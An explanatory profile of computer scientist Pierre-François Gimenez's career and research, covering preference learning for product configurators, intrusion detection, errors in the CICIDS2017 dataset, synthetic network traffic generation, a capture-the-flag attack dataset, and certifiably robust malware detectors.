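# Pierre-François Gimenez: career and research in computer security and AI risk estimation

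## Education, doctorate and academic posts

Pierre-François Gimenez is a French computer scientist in Rennes who works on detecting attacks against computers and networks. Gimenez trained in artificial intelligence, with a doctorate on working out what customers want from what earlier customers bought, and later moved into security. Most of Gimenez's papers since then are about security tools and the data researchers use to test them, but dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, also lists a 2025 paper with Malcolm Murray, Henry Papadatos, Otter Quarks and Siméon Campos on turning benchmark results (scores on fixed sets of tasks that measure what an AI model can do) into estimates of risk. That paper is part of the work of SaferAI, an organisation concerned with managing the risks of AI. Much of the worry about AI and cybercrime is about how much a model helps someone break into a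 computer, which is hard to quantify without a person who knows how break-ins work.

Intrusion detection systems, signatures and anomaly detection come up throughout Gimenez's work. An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches a network or computer and raises an alert when signs of an attack appear. Some systems use a list of signatures, the patterns that known attacks leave behind, but these miss new kinds of attack. In anomaly detection, the software learns what normal activity looks like and flags what departs from it. This can catch attacks nobody has described yet, but it can also raise false alarms about harmless activity, such as an administrator working at three in the morning.

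The third term, Bayesian network, comes from probability and means a graph of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables pointing to it. In a network about cars, an arrow might run from engine to gearbox, so that the probability of an automatic gearbox differs between electric cars and diesels. A full probability table for 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries, while a network in which no variable has more than three incoming arrows needs at most 240 numbers.

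Gimenez's *CV* starts with the doctorate, from 2015 to 2018 at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, and lists no earlier degree. Gimenez then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at LAAS-CNRS, another Toulouse laboratory, and in 2020 became an associate professor in cybersecurity in Rennes, at the engineering school CentraleSupélec and Inria, the French national institute for computer science. The thesis, for Université Paul Sabatier, is dated 10 October 2018 on CentraleSupélec's staff page, *Pierre-François Gimenez*. The same page includes a 2015 report by Gimenez on recommendation in interactive configuration, a topic that later formed half of the thesis title.

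### Learning what customers want

A configurator is a program that lets a customer put together a car or a kitchen one choice at a time. Twenty choices with five options each make about 95 trillion possible products, too many to write down in order of a customer's preference. In the thesis, Gimenez studied compact languages for expressing such rankings and ways of learning the rankings from data.

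A shop whose visitors are anonymous has a list of past sales and little else. It has no ratings, no record of what people rejected, and no answers to questions like "would you rather have this one or that one?". Most earlier methods needed those comparisons. In *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples*, Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin (2018) tried to learn preferences from sales alone. People don't always buy their favourite product, since it may be out of stock, an advertisement may have swayed them, or there may have been too many options to take in. The researchers therefore assumed a hidden ranking in which a higher product is at least as likely to sell as a lower one, and tried to recover that ranking from the sales.

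The rankings they looked for are lexicographic, meaning they order products the way a dictionary orders words. Two products are compared first on the most important attribute. If they differ there, the one with the better value ranks higher, regardless of the other attributes. If they agree, the comparison moves to the next attribute.

The paper contains a small example with 45 sales and two abstract attributes. It is easier to follow if the items sold are cars, the first attribute is colour (red, white or grey) and the second is gearbox (manual or automatic).

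| Car | Sales |
|---|---|
| Red, manual | 10 |
| Red, automatic | 9 |
| White, manual | 8 |
| White, automatic | 7 |
| Grey, manual | 6 |
| Grey, automatic | 5 |

Counting sales is enough to order the values of one attribute. Red sold 19 times, white 15 and grey 11, so red comes before white and white before grey. Manuals outsold automatics by 24 to 21. Deciding which attribute matters more is harder. Fargier and colleagues compare sales of cars that have the best colour and the wrong gearbox with sales of cars that have the best gearbox and the wrong colour. The red automatic sold 9 times, while the white manual and the grey manual sold 8 and 6 times, an average of 7. Buyers therefore seem readier to give up the gearbox than the colour, so colour goes at the top of the tree. The resulting ranking is the order of the table.

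The usual measures of distance between two rankings, Kendall's and Spearman's, penalise mistakes among the least popular products as heavily as mistakes among the favourites, which matter more for a recommender. Fargier and colleagues therefore defined a ranking loss. It is the average rank that the learnt ranking gives to a product drawn according to the sales probabilities, minus the average rank under the true ranking, divided by the number of possible products. The loss is at least 0 and less than 1. Only the first average depends on what the program learns, so minimising it is enough, and it can be estimated from the sales history even though the true ranking is hidden. In the example, the average rank of a sold car is 3.11 out of 6 with colour at the top of the tree, and would be 3.22 with the gearbox there.

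Real customers' preferences are more complicated, and the full model allows for that. In a lexicographic preference tree, the order of importance can change from branch to branch, so a buyer who has chosen red may care next about the gearbox, while one who has chosen grey may care next about the seats. The preferred value of one attribute can also depend on the value of another. A further extension puts several attributes in one node. For example, a buyer may want the seats and trim to match, ranking black with black first, beige with beige second and the two mismatches last. No tree that handles one attribute at a time can produce this order, because it would rank both cars with black seats next to each other if the seats came first, or both cars with black trim if the trim came first. A node that holds both attributes can produce it. A single node with every attribute could express any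 ranking, but the program would again have to list trillions of products, so the number of attributes per node needs a cap.

The program builds its tree greedily from the top down, repeating the comparison at every node on the sales that fit that branch. Fargier and colleagues proved that this finds the right tree if there are enough examples. Four years later, in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) gave an upper bound on the number of examples needed, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. They also showed that for the simplest trees, those with one fixed order of importance for everybody, a computer can find the tree that best fits the sales in polynomial time. In practice, this usually means that the search stays feasible as the number of attributes grows.

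The single hidden ranking is the assumption most open to doubt, because a shop's customers don't all want the same thing. The 2018 paper therefore splits the sales into clusters of similar buyers and learns one tree for each. That probably handles differences in taste, but not a discount that runs all year, because a car that sells because of its price looks the same in the sales history as one that sells because people love it.

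### Recommending the next choice

Half of the thesis is about learning a ranking, and the other half is about using it during configuration. Once the customer has chosen some values, the program should suggest a good one for the next attribute. In a 2016 workshop paper, Gimenez, Hélène Fargier and Jérôme Mengin compared two ways of doing this. The existing method finds the past sales closest to the partly configured product and bases its suggestion on them. Their own method learns a Bayesian network from the whole sales history and uses it to find the most probable value given the choices so far. With the 45 cars above and a customer who has picked red, the probability is 10 in 19 for manual and 9 in 19 for automatic, so the program suggests manual. With two attributes this is only counting again, but the network is useful when the customer has fixed twelve attributes and no earlier buyer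 chose that exact combination.

In 2020, the same three published a journal paper that widened the comparison to Bayesian networks, naive Bayesian networks and lexicographic preference trees. A naive Bayesian network assumes that the choices already made are independent of one another given the value to be recommended, which is usually false but makes the calculation very quick. Neither paper's abstract identifies a best model. Speed matters because the customer is waiting. Computing exact probabilities in a general Bayesian network can take a very long time in the worst case, whereas a preference tree gives the best value of an attribute in polynomial time.

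Gimenez continued this work after moving into security. In 2023, Gimenez and Mengin published a paper on graphical models of preference that make it efficient to find the best product. They published another at IJCAI 2024, one of the main AI conferences, on learning conditional preference networks. These are graphs in which the preferred value of each attribute depends on the attributes pointing to it, everything else being equal (for example, "if the car is red, I prefer black seats"). The 2024 method uses the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data, so it favours a more complicated network only if the network shortens the description of the data enough to offset its own added length.

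Learning from sales histories and detecting intrusions are similar problems. A sales history contains only products that somebody bought, and an anomaly detector usually learns from activity that is supposed to be normal, with few or no attacks in it. In both cases, the program must judge things it has never seen after learning only from positive examples. Gimenez's later work on synthetic network traffic also uses Bayesian networks.

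### Postdoctoral work at LAAS-CNRS

Three papers with researchers from LAAS-CNRS appeared in 2020 and 2021, all on machines for which ordinary security software is a poor fit.

The first of these settings is a building full of wireless devices. They use many protocols, new protocols keep appearing, and a detector written for one can't monitor the others. Gimenez, Jonathan Roux and colleagues (2021) addressed this with RIDS, a detector that monitors the radio signal itself, whatever the protocol. It uses autoencoders, neural networks trained to compress their input and rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on a room's ordinary radio activity rebuilds that activity well and unfamiliar signals badly, so a large error suggests an anomaly. RIDS also gives the anomaly's start and end times, main frequency and place of origin. The team recorded radio traffic with three probes in an experimental room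 and injected real attacks. They reported that RIDS detected and diagnosed anomalies efficiently in the 400–500 MHz and 800–900 MHz bands, which conventional tools generally don't cover well.

Earlier research had shown that anomaly detection could work on an avionics application, but an alert is of little use if nobody on board can tell what it means. Aliénor Damien, Gimenez and colleagues (2020) added a diagnosis step. Their system derives a signature from each alert and compares it with a database of known cases, which engineers update over the life of the aircraft. Signatures are a sensible complement to anomaly detection because they are good at identifying the problems it detects. The researchers ran the system on a real avionic computer and reported good classification accuracy and acceptable resource use.

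Malcolm Bourdon, Gimenez and colleagues (2020) studied how to detect attacks on the small, nearly identical devices that energy companies install by the thousand to manage factories and power grids. Their method compares readings from the processors' built-in counters, which record low-level events such as executed instructions. If one device's readings differ from the others', something may be wrong with it. This comparison doesn't require a model of the software the devices run. The team sampled data from 100 Raspberry Pi computers to simulate about 10,000 devices and reported high detection rates across several software profiles and kinds of attack. The method needs most of the devices to be uncompromised, because if an attacker took over nearly all of them at once, the clean ones would be the outliers.

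### Rennes

Through the post in Rennes, Gimenez became a member of IRISA, a laboratory that CentraleSupélec runs with eight other institutions, including Inria and the CNRS. Gimenez belonged to the security team CIDRE, which has since become PIRAT. The entry in RNSR, France's register of research structures, *PIRAT Protection de l’information et résistances aux attaques* (2024), dates the team's creation to 2024 and lists the CNRS, Université de Rennes, Inria and CentraleSupélec as its parent institutions. It gives Valérie Viet Triem Tong as the contact for PIRAT; CentraleSupélec (2024) named her as head of CIDRE. PIRAT aims to study the whole chain of an attack and devise countermeasures.

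Gimenez is now a research scientist at Inria, still in PIRAT. Neither the CV nor the CentraleSupélec page gives the date of the move or the grade of the post. The CV, which goes up to 2024, still lists the associate professorship, and the CentraleSupélec page, which includes publications up to May 2025, still gives a CentraleSupélec e-mail address. Staff pages go out of date, so this is weak evidence of when he moved.

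Much of the team's research is part of a national programme, the PEPR Cybersécurité, and Gimenez's CV lists two of its projects. Superviz (2022–2028) is about monitoring large and varied systems for attacks, including stealthy targeted attacks and attacks that hit many victims at once. REV (2023–2028) covers how people find and exploit vulnerabilities, from hardware to communications, and the legal side of this work. Gimenez also takes part in DefMal (2022–2028), a project on malware. To support PIRAT's malware research, CentraleSupélec has advertised a 24-month engineering post in the team to organise malware data and help build a portal for sharing it with the high-security laboratory in Nancy.

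A newer collaboration, DeceptIA (2025–2027), joins Inria with the German AI research centre DFKI and Osaka Metropolitan University. The partners study honeypots, decoy machines that researchers put online so they can observe attackers breaking into them. They want honeypots that adapt to an attacker during an attack, and are also working on a phishing detector that explains its decisions to users. Gimenez led the Inria side of an earlier partnership, SecGen, on synthetic data.

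Gimenez co-supervises all five doctoral students listed on the CV. Maxime Lanvin, Adrien Schoen and Fanny Dijoud work on intrusion detection or the traffic used to test it. Vincent Raulin studies how malware behaves as it runs, and Grégor Quetel works on detecting attacks by instrumenting parsers, the programs that work out the structure of an input. Gimenez also sat on the jury for Bourdon's thesis defence in 2021, and has reviewed for AAAI, IJCAI and ECAI in artificial intelligence and for DSN, EICC and several journals in security.

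## Research on intrusion detection and network traffic

Testing an intrusion detection system (IDS) requires recorded traffic with the attacks labeled. Companies rarely share their recordings, which are full of confidential information, so much of the field relies on a few public datasets that researchers made in laboratories. Labeling errors in those datasets make the published detection rates inaccurate.

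### Errors in the test data

CICIDS2017, one of the most widely used datasets, holds roughly 50 GB of traffic recorded from about 15 machines over five days. In December 2022, Maxime Lanvin, Gimenez and four colleagues presented *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, which reported faults in the recording and the labels. Some packets (the small units in which networks carry data) appeared twice, and others appeared in the wrong order. The dataset's makers had also incorrectly labelled one of the attacks they carried out, a port scan, in which an attacker tries many of a machine's numbered ports to see which services respond.

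The recording faults matter because most detectors use summaries computed from packets, not the raw packets. A duplicated packet inflates the counts in a summary, and a reply recorded before its request can make the server look like the client. Because the original labels omit the scan, a detector that raised 100 alerts during it would be scored as having 100 false alarms instead of 100 detections.

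Lanvin and colleagues corrected the faults and measured the effect on supervised detectors, which learn from labelled examples of both attacks and normal traffic. If a scan is mislabelled as normal traffic, a detector can learn that scans are harmless, then lose points in testing if it recognises one anyway. The differences in measured performance were large enough that the researchers mentioned them in the paper's title. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, a separate review of CICIDS2017 and a 2018 successor, reports many more undocumented errors, including some in how the makers staged the attacks. Comparisons of detectors based on the uncorrected files are therefore somewhat suspect, particularly when the scores differ by only a point or two.

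### Explaining an alert

The researchers found the unlabelled port scan with a tool they had built to explain to analysts why an anomaly detector had raised an alert. A signature-based alert identifies the attack it matched, but an anomaly detector's alert may be only a single number above a threshold. In *Towards Understanding Alerts raised by Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2023) argued that checking such alerts without an explanation is too expensive or impossible for analysts.

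Their method, AE-pvalues, explains alerts from detectors that, like RIDS, flag inputs an autoencoder reconstructs badly. Here the inputs are network connections. The attribute with the largest reconstruction error may not explain the alert, because some attributes are always hard to reconstruct.

AE-pvalues compares each attribute's error with the errors that the same attribute produces in normal traffic. In an invented example, an alert has an error of 0.4 on the connection's duration and 0.1 on its protocol. If 30% of normal connections have a duration error of at least 0.4, the p-value for duration is 0.3. If only one normal connection in a thousand has a protocol error of at least 0.1, the p-value for protocol is 0.001. A smaller p-value means a more abnormal error, so the protocol ranks first in the explanation even though its error is only a quarter as large. The analyst gets a list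 of all the attributes, from most to least abnormal.

Methods for explaining alerts are hard to test because nobody knows the right explanation for a real alert. The team therefore took ordinary connections, altered one known attribute, such as the protocol, and checked how high each method ranked that attribute. In a talk with the same title, Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2024) illustrated another difficulty with the false statement "1 + 1 = 0". The error could be in the 0, the plus sign or either of the 1s, and each answer is defensible. Correlated network attributes create the same ambiguity. For example, a web server that returns status code 200 also returns the message "OK". The researchers therefore scored the methods again, allowing for correlated attributes.

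The comparison included ranking by the raw size of the error, ranking at random, and SHAP, a general technique based on game theory that divides a model's output among its inputs. A perfect method would have a mean rank of 1.

| Method | Mean rank of the altered attribute | Mean rank, allowing for correlation | Time per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AE-pvalues | 1.39 | 1.02 | 1.9 ms |
| Raw error | 1.49 | 1.07 | 1.0 ms |
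| SHAP | 2.15 | 1.26 | 28 s |
| Random | 7.8 | 1.85 | – |

AE-pvalues came first on both scores, but only slightly ahead of the raw error, which is even simpler. Its advantage over SHAP matters much more in practice, since a thousand alerts would take SHAP nearly eight hours and AE-pvalues about two seconds. The allowance for correlation makes the test rather easy, given that random guessing gets 1.85. The test also doesn't cover changes to several attributes at once, which real attacks usually involve.

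In one worked example, an attacker was guessing passwords on a web login page. The explanation listed the browser and operating system first, followed by the server's responses and the number of requests already made over the same connection, which had reached 84. An analyst could use this information. Another example was a false alarm about a connection with nearly nine million response packets. The explanation listed the packet count among the five most abnormal attributes, along with the port and the state of the connection.

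Lanvin and colleagues also grouped alerts with similar explanations, so that an analyst can deal with a whole cluster at a time. They found the unlabelled port scan in CICIDS2017 this way, by investigating many apparent false alarms whose explanations pointed to strange connection states. The code is public, and according to the PyPI page for *AE-pvalues*, a user needs only a trained autoencoder, some normal data and the records to explain. *Advancing Network Intrusion Detection*, Lanvin's 2024 doctoral thesis, combines the work on datasets and explanations with work on reducing false alarms.

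### Generating realistic traffic

Correcting an old dataset doesn't make it larger or more varied. One alternative is to set up a network of machines running programs that imitate employees browsing and sending e-mail. This avoids the privacy problem, but anyone who wants a different network has to run the whole simulation again. Schoen's doctoral work with Gimenez was on an option that needs fewer resources, which is to train a model on existing traffic and use it to generate more.

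Most of this work uses network flows, which are records that each summarize one exchange between two machines. A flow covers the packets that share the same source and destination addresses, ports and transport protocol, and it gives totals such as the duration and the number of bytes. Synthetic network traffic here means flow records that a model generates to imitate real ones.

Synthetic network traffic is hard to evaluate because hardly anyone can spot flaws in a table of flows by eye, as people can in a generated photograph. Schoen's first thesis paper, *Towards generic quality assessment of synthetic traffic for evaluating intrusion detection systems*, adapted criteria from image and text generation. In later work the group settled on four criteria. Generated flows should look like real ones (realism), cover the whole range of real ones (diversity), not be copies of the training data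 (novelty), and obey the rules of network protocols (compliance). For example, a flow that uses the protocol UDP can't carry the flags of another protocol, TCP.

Schoen, Blanc and colleagues (2024), in *A tale of two methods*, used measures of this kind to compare Bayesian networks with generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one neural network produces fake data while another learns to distinguish it from real data, and each improves by competing with the other. GANs were popular, but their evaluations had often ignored compliance. By the paper's measures, the Bayesian networks produced more realistic and useful traffic than GANs designed for network data, and did so with less computation. This makes sense because flow records have only about a dozen columns, and a Bayesian network needs only an arrow from protocol to flags to learn which flags go with which protocol. The study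 covers only legitimate traffic.

In the same group's next paper, CTGAN, a GAN for tables in general rather than network data, beat the plain Bayesian network on most measures. The Bayesian network did badly on numerical columns such as byte counts, but it broke fewer protocol rules and took 12 minutes to train, against more than 29 hours for CTGAN. "Bayesian networks beat GANs" therefore seems too strong as a general rule, though Bayesian networks are a very good first thing to try.

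### FlowChronicle

Many models of both kinds in that comparison generate each flow independently of the others, although real flows come in sequences. Before a browser can open a web page, the computer usually has to look up the site's address on a DNS server, so one click produces a lookup and then a web request from the same machine. A model that generates flows independently may produce the right number of each and still include machines that make many lookups but never send a web request.

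*FlowChronicle* (Cüppers, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for preserving these sequences. Gimenez was one of the paper's four authors. The collaboration was part of SecGen, a 2023–2025 partnership between Inria and CISPA, a German information security centre in Saarbrücken, and Gimenez hosted Joscha Cüppers in Rennes for a research stay. The fullest account of the method is a chapter of Cüppers's doctoral thesis, *Discovering Actionable Insights from Event Sequences* (2025).

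FlowChronicle describes traffic with patterns. A pattern is a small table with one row per flow, and the program really did find one for a lookup followed by a web request. Simplified, it looks like this:

| Flow | Source | Destination | Protocol | Port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | any machine, call it A | free | UDP | 53 |
| Web request | A | free | TCP | 80 |

Some cells have a fixed value, such as port 53. Others are free, and a Bayesian network attached to the pattern gives the probabilities of their values. The rest reuse an earlier value, as the second row does with A. The program is not allowed to fix an address, because the researchers wanted it to learn how machines behave in general, not the habits of one machine.

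The program decides which patterns to keep using the minimum description length principle, which Gimenez and Mengin applied to preferences in the same year. It looks for the set of patterns M that minimises L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the patterns and L(D|M) is the number needed to write down the traffic D using them. Suppose 32 machines are equally active, so that naming one takes 5 bits. Without the pattern, the two sources of a lookup and a request take 10 bits. With it they take 5, because the second source is a copy of the first. Over 1,000 such pairs this saves 5,000 bits, far more than it takes to write the pattern down once. A pattern that occurred twice would save fewer bits than it takes to write down, which keeps the program from treating coincidences as patterns.

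The search starts with patterns that fix two values in a single flow. The program then tries to extend them by fixing another value, adding a flow, merging two patterns or reusing an address. It keeps a change if it shortens the total description, and drops old patterns that have become redundant. Every flow in the training data must belong to exactly one occurrence of a pattern, and a catch-all pattern with only free cells covers the remaining flows. Finding the best assignment is computationally intractable in general, so the program assigns flows greedily, starting with the patterns that cover the most flows.

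To generate traffic, the program draws a pattern according to how often it occurred, picks a starting time from the times of day when it tended to occur, and draws the delays between its flows. The Bayesian network then fills the free cells, which determine the values of the reused ones. For the pattern above, the program might have a machine make a lookup at 10:02 and contact a web server a moment later.

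The researchers tested this on CIDDS-001, which holds four weeks of simulated traffic from 30 machines. They trained each generator on the third week and used the fourth as a reference. They reasoned that no generator could be expected to imitate one week more closely than another week from the same network resembles it. The table below shows three of the eight measures included in the average rank.

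| Generator | Realism (density) | Diversity (coverage) | Protocol errors (lower is better) | Average rank | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth week (reference) | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.00 | – | – |
| FlowChronicle | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 2.1 | 106 h 54 min |
| CTGAN | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 3.0 | 29 h 12 min |
| Bayesian network, five flows at a time | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 3.9 | 31 min |
| Bayesian network, single flows | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 5.3 | 12 min |
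| Transformer | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 5.4 | 84 h 2 min |
| E-WGAN-GP (a GAN for network flows) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 7.0 | 36 min |

One measure isn't enough to evaluate a generator. The transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, had the highest realism score of any generator but almost no diversity, because it learned to repeat the same sequence of flows over and over.

None of this tests whether the synthetic flows come in a realistic order, which was the aim of the work. For categories such as ports, the team trained one neural network on real traffic and another on synthetic traffic to predict the next value, then compared their accuracy on a week of data that neither had seen. For numbers such as byte counts, they compared how strongly each value depends on earlier ones in real and synthetic traffic. FlowChronicle came closest to the reference overall. The test on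 categories is more convincing, because the numerical test probably doesn't measure order very well. To the researchers' surprise, E-WGAN-GP also did well on the numerical test, although it generates each flow independently and so can't have learned anything about order.

Cüppers acknowledges several drawbacks. FlowChronicle was the slowest method to train and then needed another 85 hours to generate its data, while the Bayesian networks generated theirs in less than a minute. The patterns can't express a flow that repeats an arbitrary number of times, as in video streaming. All the multi-flow patterns the researchers identified involved the web, and one of them, a secure web request followed by a lookup, probably lacks the later requests that should complete it. However, a person can read the patterns and delete a bad one or add a new one without retraining the model, which is hard to do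 with a neural network.

Scripted users produced the traffic in CIDDS-001, so a perfect score for realism would mean that the synthetic traffic perfectly imitated a simulation. SecGen's plan was to judge synthetic data by how an IDS performs on it, which is closer to what users of the data care about, but the FlowChronicle experiments don't include an IDS.

Other groups have since worked on the same problem. *NetSSM* (2025) describes a generator that produces sessions in which several flows interleave. It uses state space models, which are neural networks that carry a running memory through a long sequence. Gimenez was the sole author of *Synthetic Network Traffic Generation for Intrusion Detection Systems*, a systematic literature review for a workshop at the 2025 ESORICS security conference. *TADAM*, another 2025 paper in CentraleSupélec's list, written with Lénaïg Cornanguer, also deals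 with order and timing. It is about learning timed automata, diagrams of a system's states with time limits on the moves between them, from noisy observations.

### Recording human attackers

FlowChronicle and the earlier generators produce only harmless traffic, so attack data must come from another source. Gimenez's CV lists a paper at the 2025 RAID conference on CasinoLimit, a dataset from a capture-the-flag competition. In these competitions, teams break into deliberately vulnerable machines to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. *Étude approfondie des jeux de données d'attaque* (Kilian, Viet Triem Tong and Lalande, 2025), written in French, gives an earlier account of how the team made the dataset.

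In this competition, 113 teams each attacked their own isolated copy of a network of four machines. Players started with a login for the first machine and used it to reach a second, whose webcam showed a meeting-room board with part of a password on it. After guessing the missing characters, they entered a third machine, took full control of it through a known flaw in Linux, and altered the database of an internal website. They then received the flag by e-mail. The organisers collected about 500 GB of network traffic and 40 GB of system logs.

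The labels use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, so they are more detailed than "attack" or "normal". Software proposed a technique for each suspicious event in the system logs, which a junior analyst and then a senior one checked. For the network data, the team identified the commands that produce traffic and searched for flows between the right machines at the right time. Kilian and colleagues still call the process long and tedious.

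Because so many players attacked the same target, their methods can be compared. They kept returning to discovery, the stage at which an attacker finds out what is there. Their tools also differed in how visible they were on the network. One use of the scanner nmap produced 728 flows on average, while one use of curl, which fetches a single web address, produced one. A detector that watches only the network is therefore much more likely to catch a player using nmap than one using curl.

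The CasinoLimit dataset includes no ordinary users, so it can't be used to measure how many false alarms a detector would raise. The scenario has only one known route to the flag, and a 12-hour limit ruled out slow attacks in which an intruder leaves and comes back weeks later. Kilian and colleagues therefore don't regard the data as representative of a real intrusion test, and they plan to add harmless traffic. FKIE-CAD, a German cyber-defence research group, lists 114 attack campaigns in the public release, slightly more than the French paper counts, with labels from every ATT&CK tactic except initial access and execution.

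ATT&CK is also the basis of ROSCA, a 2025 workshop paper by Garcia, Lahmadi, Gimenez and Sala on correlating and prioritizing security alerts. A single intrusion can set off alerts on several machines, and an analyst can better decide what to do when they appear as one attack in progress than when they appear separately in a long queue.

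## Research on malware detection and injection attacks

Gimenez's work on Android malware is about fairer tests of detectors, while his later work on Windows malware and injection attacks is about proofs. A high test score is weak evidence about programs outside the test, particularly ones that an attacker has altered to get past the detector. A proved guarantee covers every program that fits its assumptions, including programs nobody has written yet, but it is of little use if real attackers don't fit those assumptions.

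### Skewed Android datasets

A dataset for testing Android malware detectors needs both malicious and harmless apps, and researchers often get them from different places. If the malicious apps date from 2012 and the harmless ones from 2018, a detector can score very well by learning to recognise old apps, but it will then miss new malware. Tomás Concepción Miranda, Gimenez and colleagues worked on this problem in *Debiasing Android Malware Datasets* (2022), and it was also the subject of Concepción Miranda's doctoral thesis. The thesis abstract, in IRISA's *M. Tomas CONCEPCION MIRANDA, équipe CIDRE, soutiendra publiquement ses travaux de thèse* (2022), describes the older datasets as low in quality and says that the choice of data can produce "outstanding but overestimated results".

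The researchers compare a dataset with the population it is supposed to represent, such as all the apps on a market. They describe each app by a dozen characteristics, including its size, its year and whether it uses the internet or Bluetooth, and put apps with the same values in one class. A chi-squared test measures how much the class proportions differ from those in a large sample of the market. To correct a dataset, an algorithm removes some apps and adds some from other collections until the difference is below a chosen limit.

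The correction can remove most of a dataset. In *Dada*, the data release that accompanies the paper, Concepcion Miranda and Viet Triem Tong give the example of Drebin, a well-known collection of 5,304 malicious apps. To make it resemble 30,000 apps from the AndroZoo repository, the algorithm removed 4,596 apps and added 103, which left 811.

The tests also change, so that the detector trains on apps from before a certain year and classifies later ones, as it would in real use. Half of the training apps are malicious, but by default only 5% of the test apps are, which makes a larger share of the alerts false. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 90% of malware and wrongly flag 5% of harmless apps. On 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless apps, it would raise 900 correct alerts and 50 false ones. On 100 malicious and 1,900 harmless apps, it would raise 90 correct alerts and 95 false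 ones.

According to IRISA, malware was harder to detect in the corrected data, so the skew probably inflated earlier scores. The corrected sets can be very small, though. In the Drebin example, the test data for 2014 contain 40 apps, two of them malicious, so the detection rate for that year can only be 0, 50 or 100%. The algorithm also can't correct for a characteristic that isn't on its list.

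### Malware detectors with a guarantee

Even perfectly representative data contain only malware that already exists. An attacker can create an adversarial example by altering a malicious program until a particular detector lets it through. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) looked for detectors that provably withstand such changes. (Mario Fritz is also an author of a SaferAI report.) The detectors use static analysis, which examines a Windows program's file without running it.

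Many guarantees against adversarial examples cover only small changes. This suits images, since a forged bank logo must still look like the bank's logo. But victims don't look at a program's bytes, so an attacker can add as much content as they like provided the program still works. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), the detectors' certified accuracy (the share of programs they provably classify correctly) fell as the inserted content grew, and reached zero when the insertion was as large as the original file. Researchers are still working on randomized smoothing, which bases the decision on many randomly altered versions of the input. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) use it with feature removal and targeted noise in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*.

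Gimenez and colleagues limit the kinds of change an attacker can make to a program instead of the size of those changes. They write M for the set of transformations available to the attacker, and P ≤ P′ if those transformations, in any number of steps, can turn program P into program P′. A detector is robust if, whenever it flags P and P ≤ P′, it also flags P′. A robust detector can still miss P itself, and a detector that flags every program is robust, so accuracy still has to be measured with ordinary tests.

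Their design relies on the fact that, without a program's source code, it is easy to add things to the program but hard to remove things it needs. An attacker can therefore easily raise a feature such as the number of functions the program imports, but not easily lower it. If every feature is like this and the detector is monotone, meaning that its score never falls when a feature rises, then adding things never makes the program look less suspicious. Formally, let φ(P) be the features of program P, let f be the score, and let P ≤ P′ mean that P′ is P with things added. Then P ≤ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), which implies f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)). Other researchers had proposed monotone malware detectors in 2018, and Gimenez and colleagues extended the idea by tying the guarantee to an explicit set of transformations.

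Proportions don't work as features for malware detection because adding content to a file can lower them. If 20 of a file's 100 characters are the letter x, adding 100 other characters lowers the proportion from 20% to 10%, although the count is still 20. EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, includes such proportions, so the researchers chose by hand 40 features whose values are hard to reduce without the source code.

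They also argued that, conversely, any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably transformed features. If this is right, a monotone detector can in principle be as accurate as any other robust one. But the construction orders programs by the robust detector's own scores, so it requires already having that detector and doesn't help find it. The proof also has a small gap, because it assumes that a robust detector's score never falls, while the definition allows a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 if the threshold is 0.5. Applying the argument to the yes-or-no verdict instead of the score seems to fix this.

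### The cost in accuracy

The team trained detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless programs. The test set had 4,611 harmless programs and 55,000 malicious ones, from 550 malware families that were not in the training data. The team measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 50%. To test robustness, the team ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs that the detector had caught, and counted how many it still caught after every attack. Random forests and boosted trees, two of the models in the table, both combine many decision trees.

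| Detector | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 100% |

Only the two monotone detectors with the 40 features have the guarantee, which lowers the AUC of the boosted trees by 16 points and that of the neural network by 21. Measured robustness rises by one point for the trees and doesn't change for the network, which had already withstood every attack. The guarantee still has value, because each attack was limited to 60 seconds and a more patient attacker might do better. Still, the researchers thought the best trade-off was the random forest with the 40 features, which has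 no guarantee. The EMBER results show that monotonicity doesn't help without suitable features.

Choosing features by hand requires an expert who knows what attackers can do, so Gimenez and colleagues built ERDALT, which learns this from examples of altered malware. If an attacker replaces one call to a system function with a call to an equivalent function, the count of the old function falls by one and the count of the new one rises by one. Their sum stays the same, which makes it a safe feature. ERDALT's first layer learns combinations of this kind, and a monotone neural network then classifies the program.

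Training adjusts the first layer, L, so that L(δ) is never negative for the change δ that each known transformation makes to the features. Since L is linear, the effects of successive transformations add up, so their total can't be negative either. The detector is therefore provably robust if the list of possible changes is finite and the training covers all of it. In practice the list came from 1,033 adversarial examples, so the researchers call ERDALT only empirically robust.

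They compared it with two simpler defences that used the same examples. Adversarial training adds altered malware to the training data. Feature selection drops every feature that a known attack lowered. All the results below are for EMBER features.

| Defence | Detector | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |
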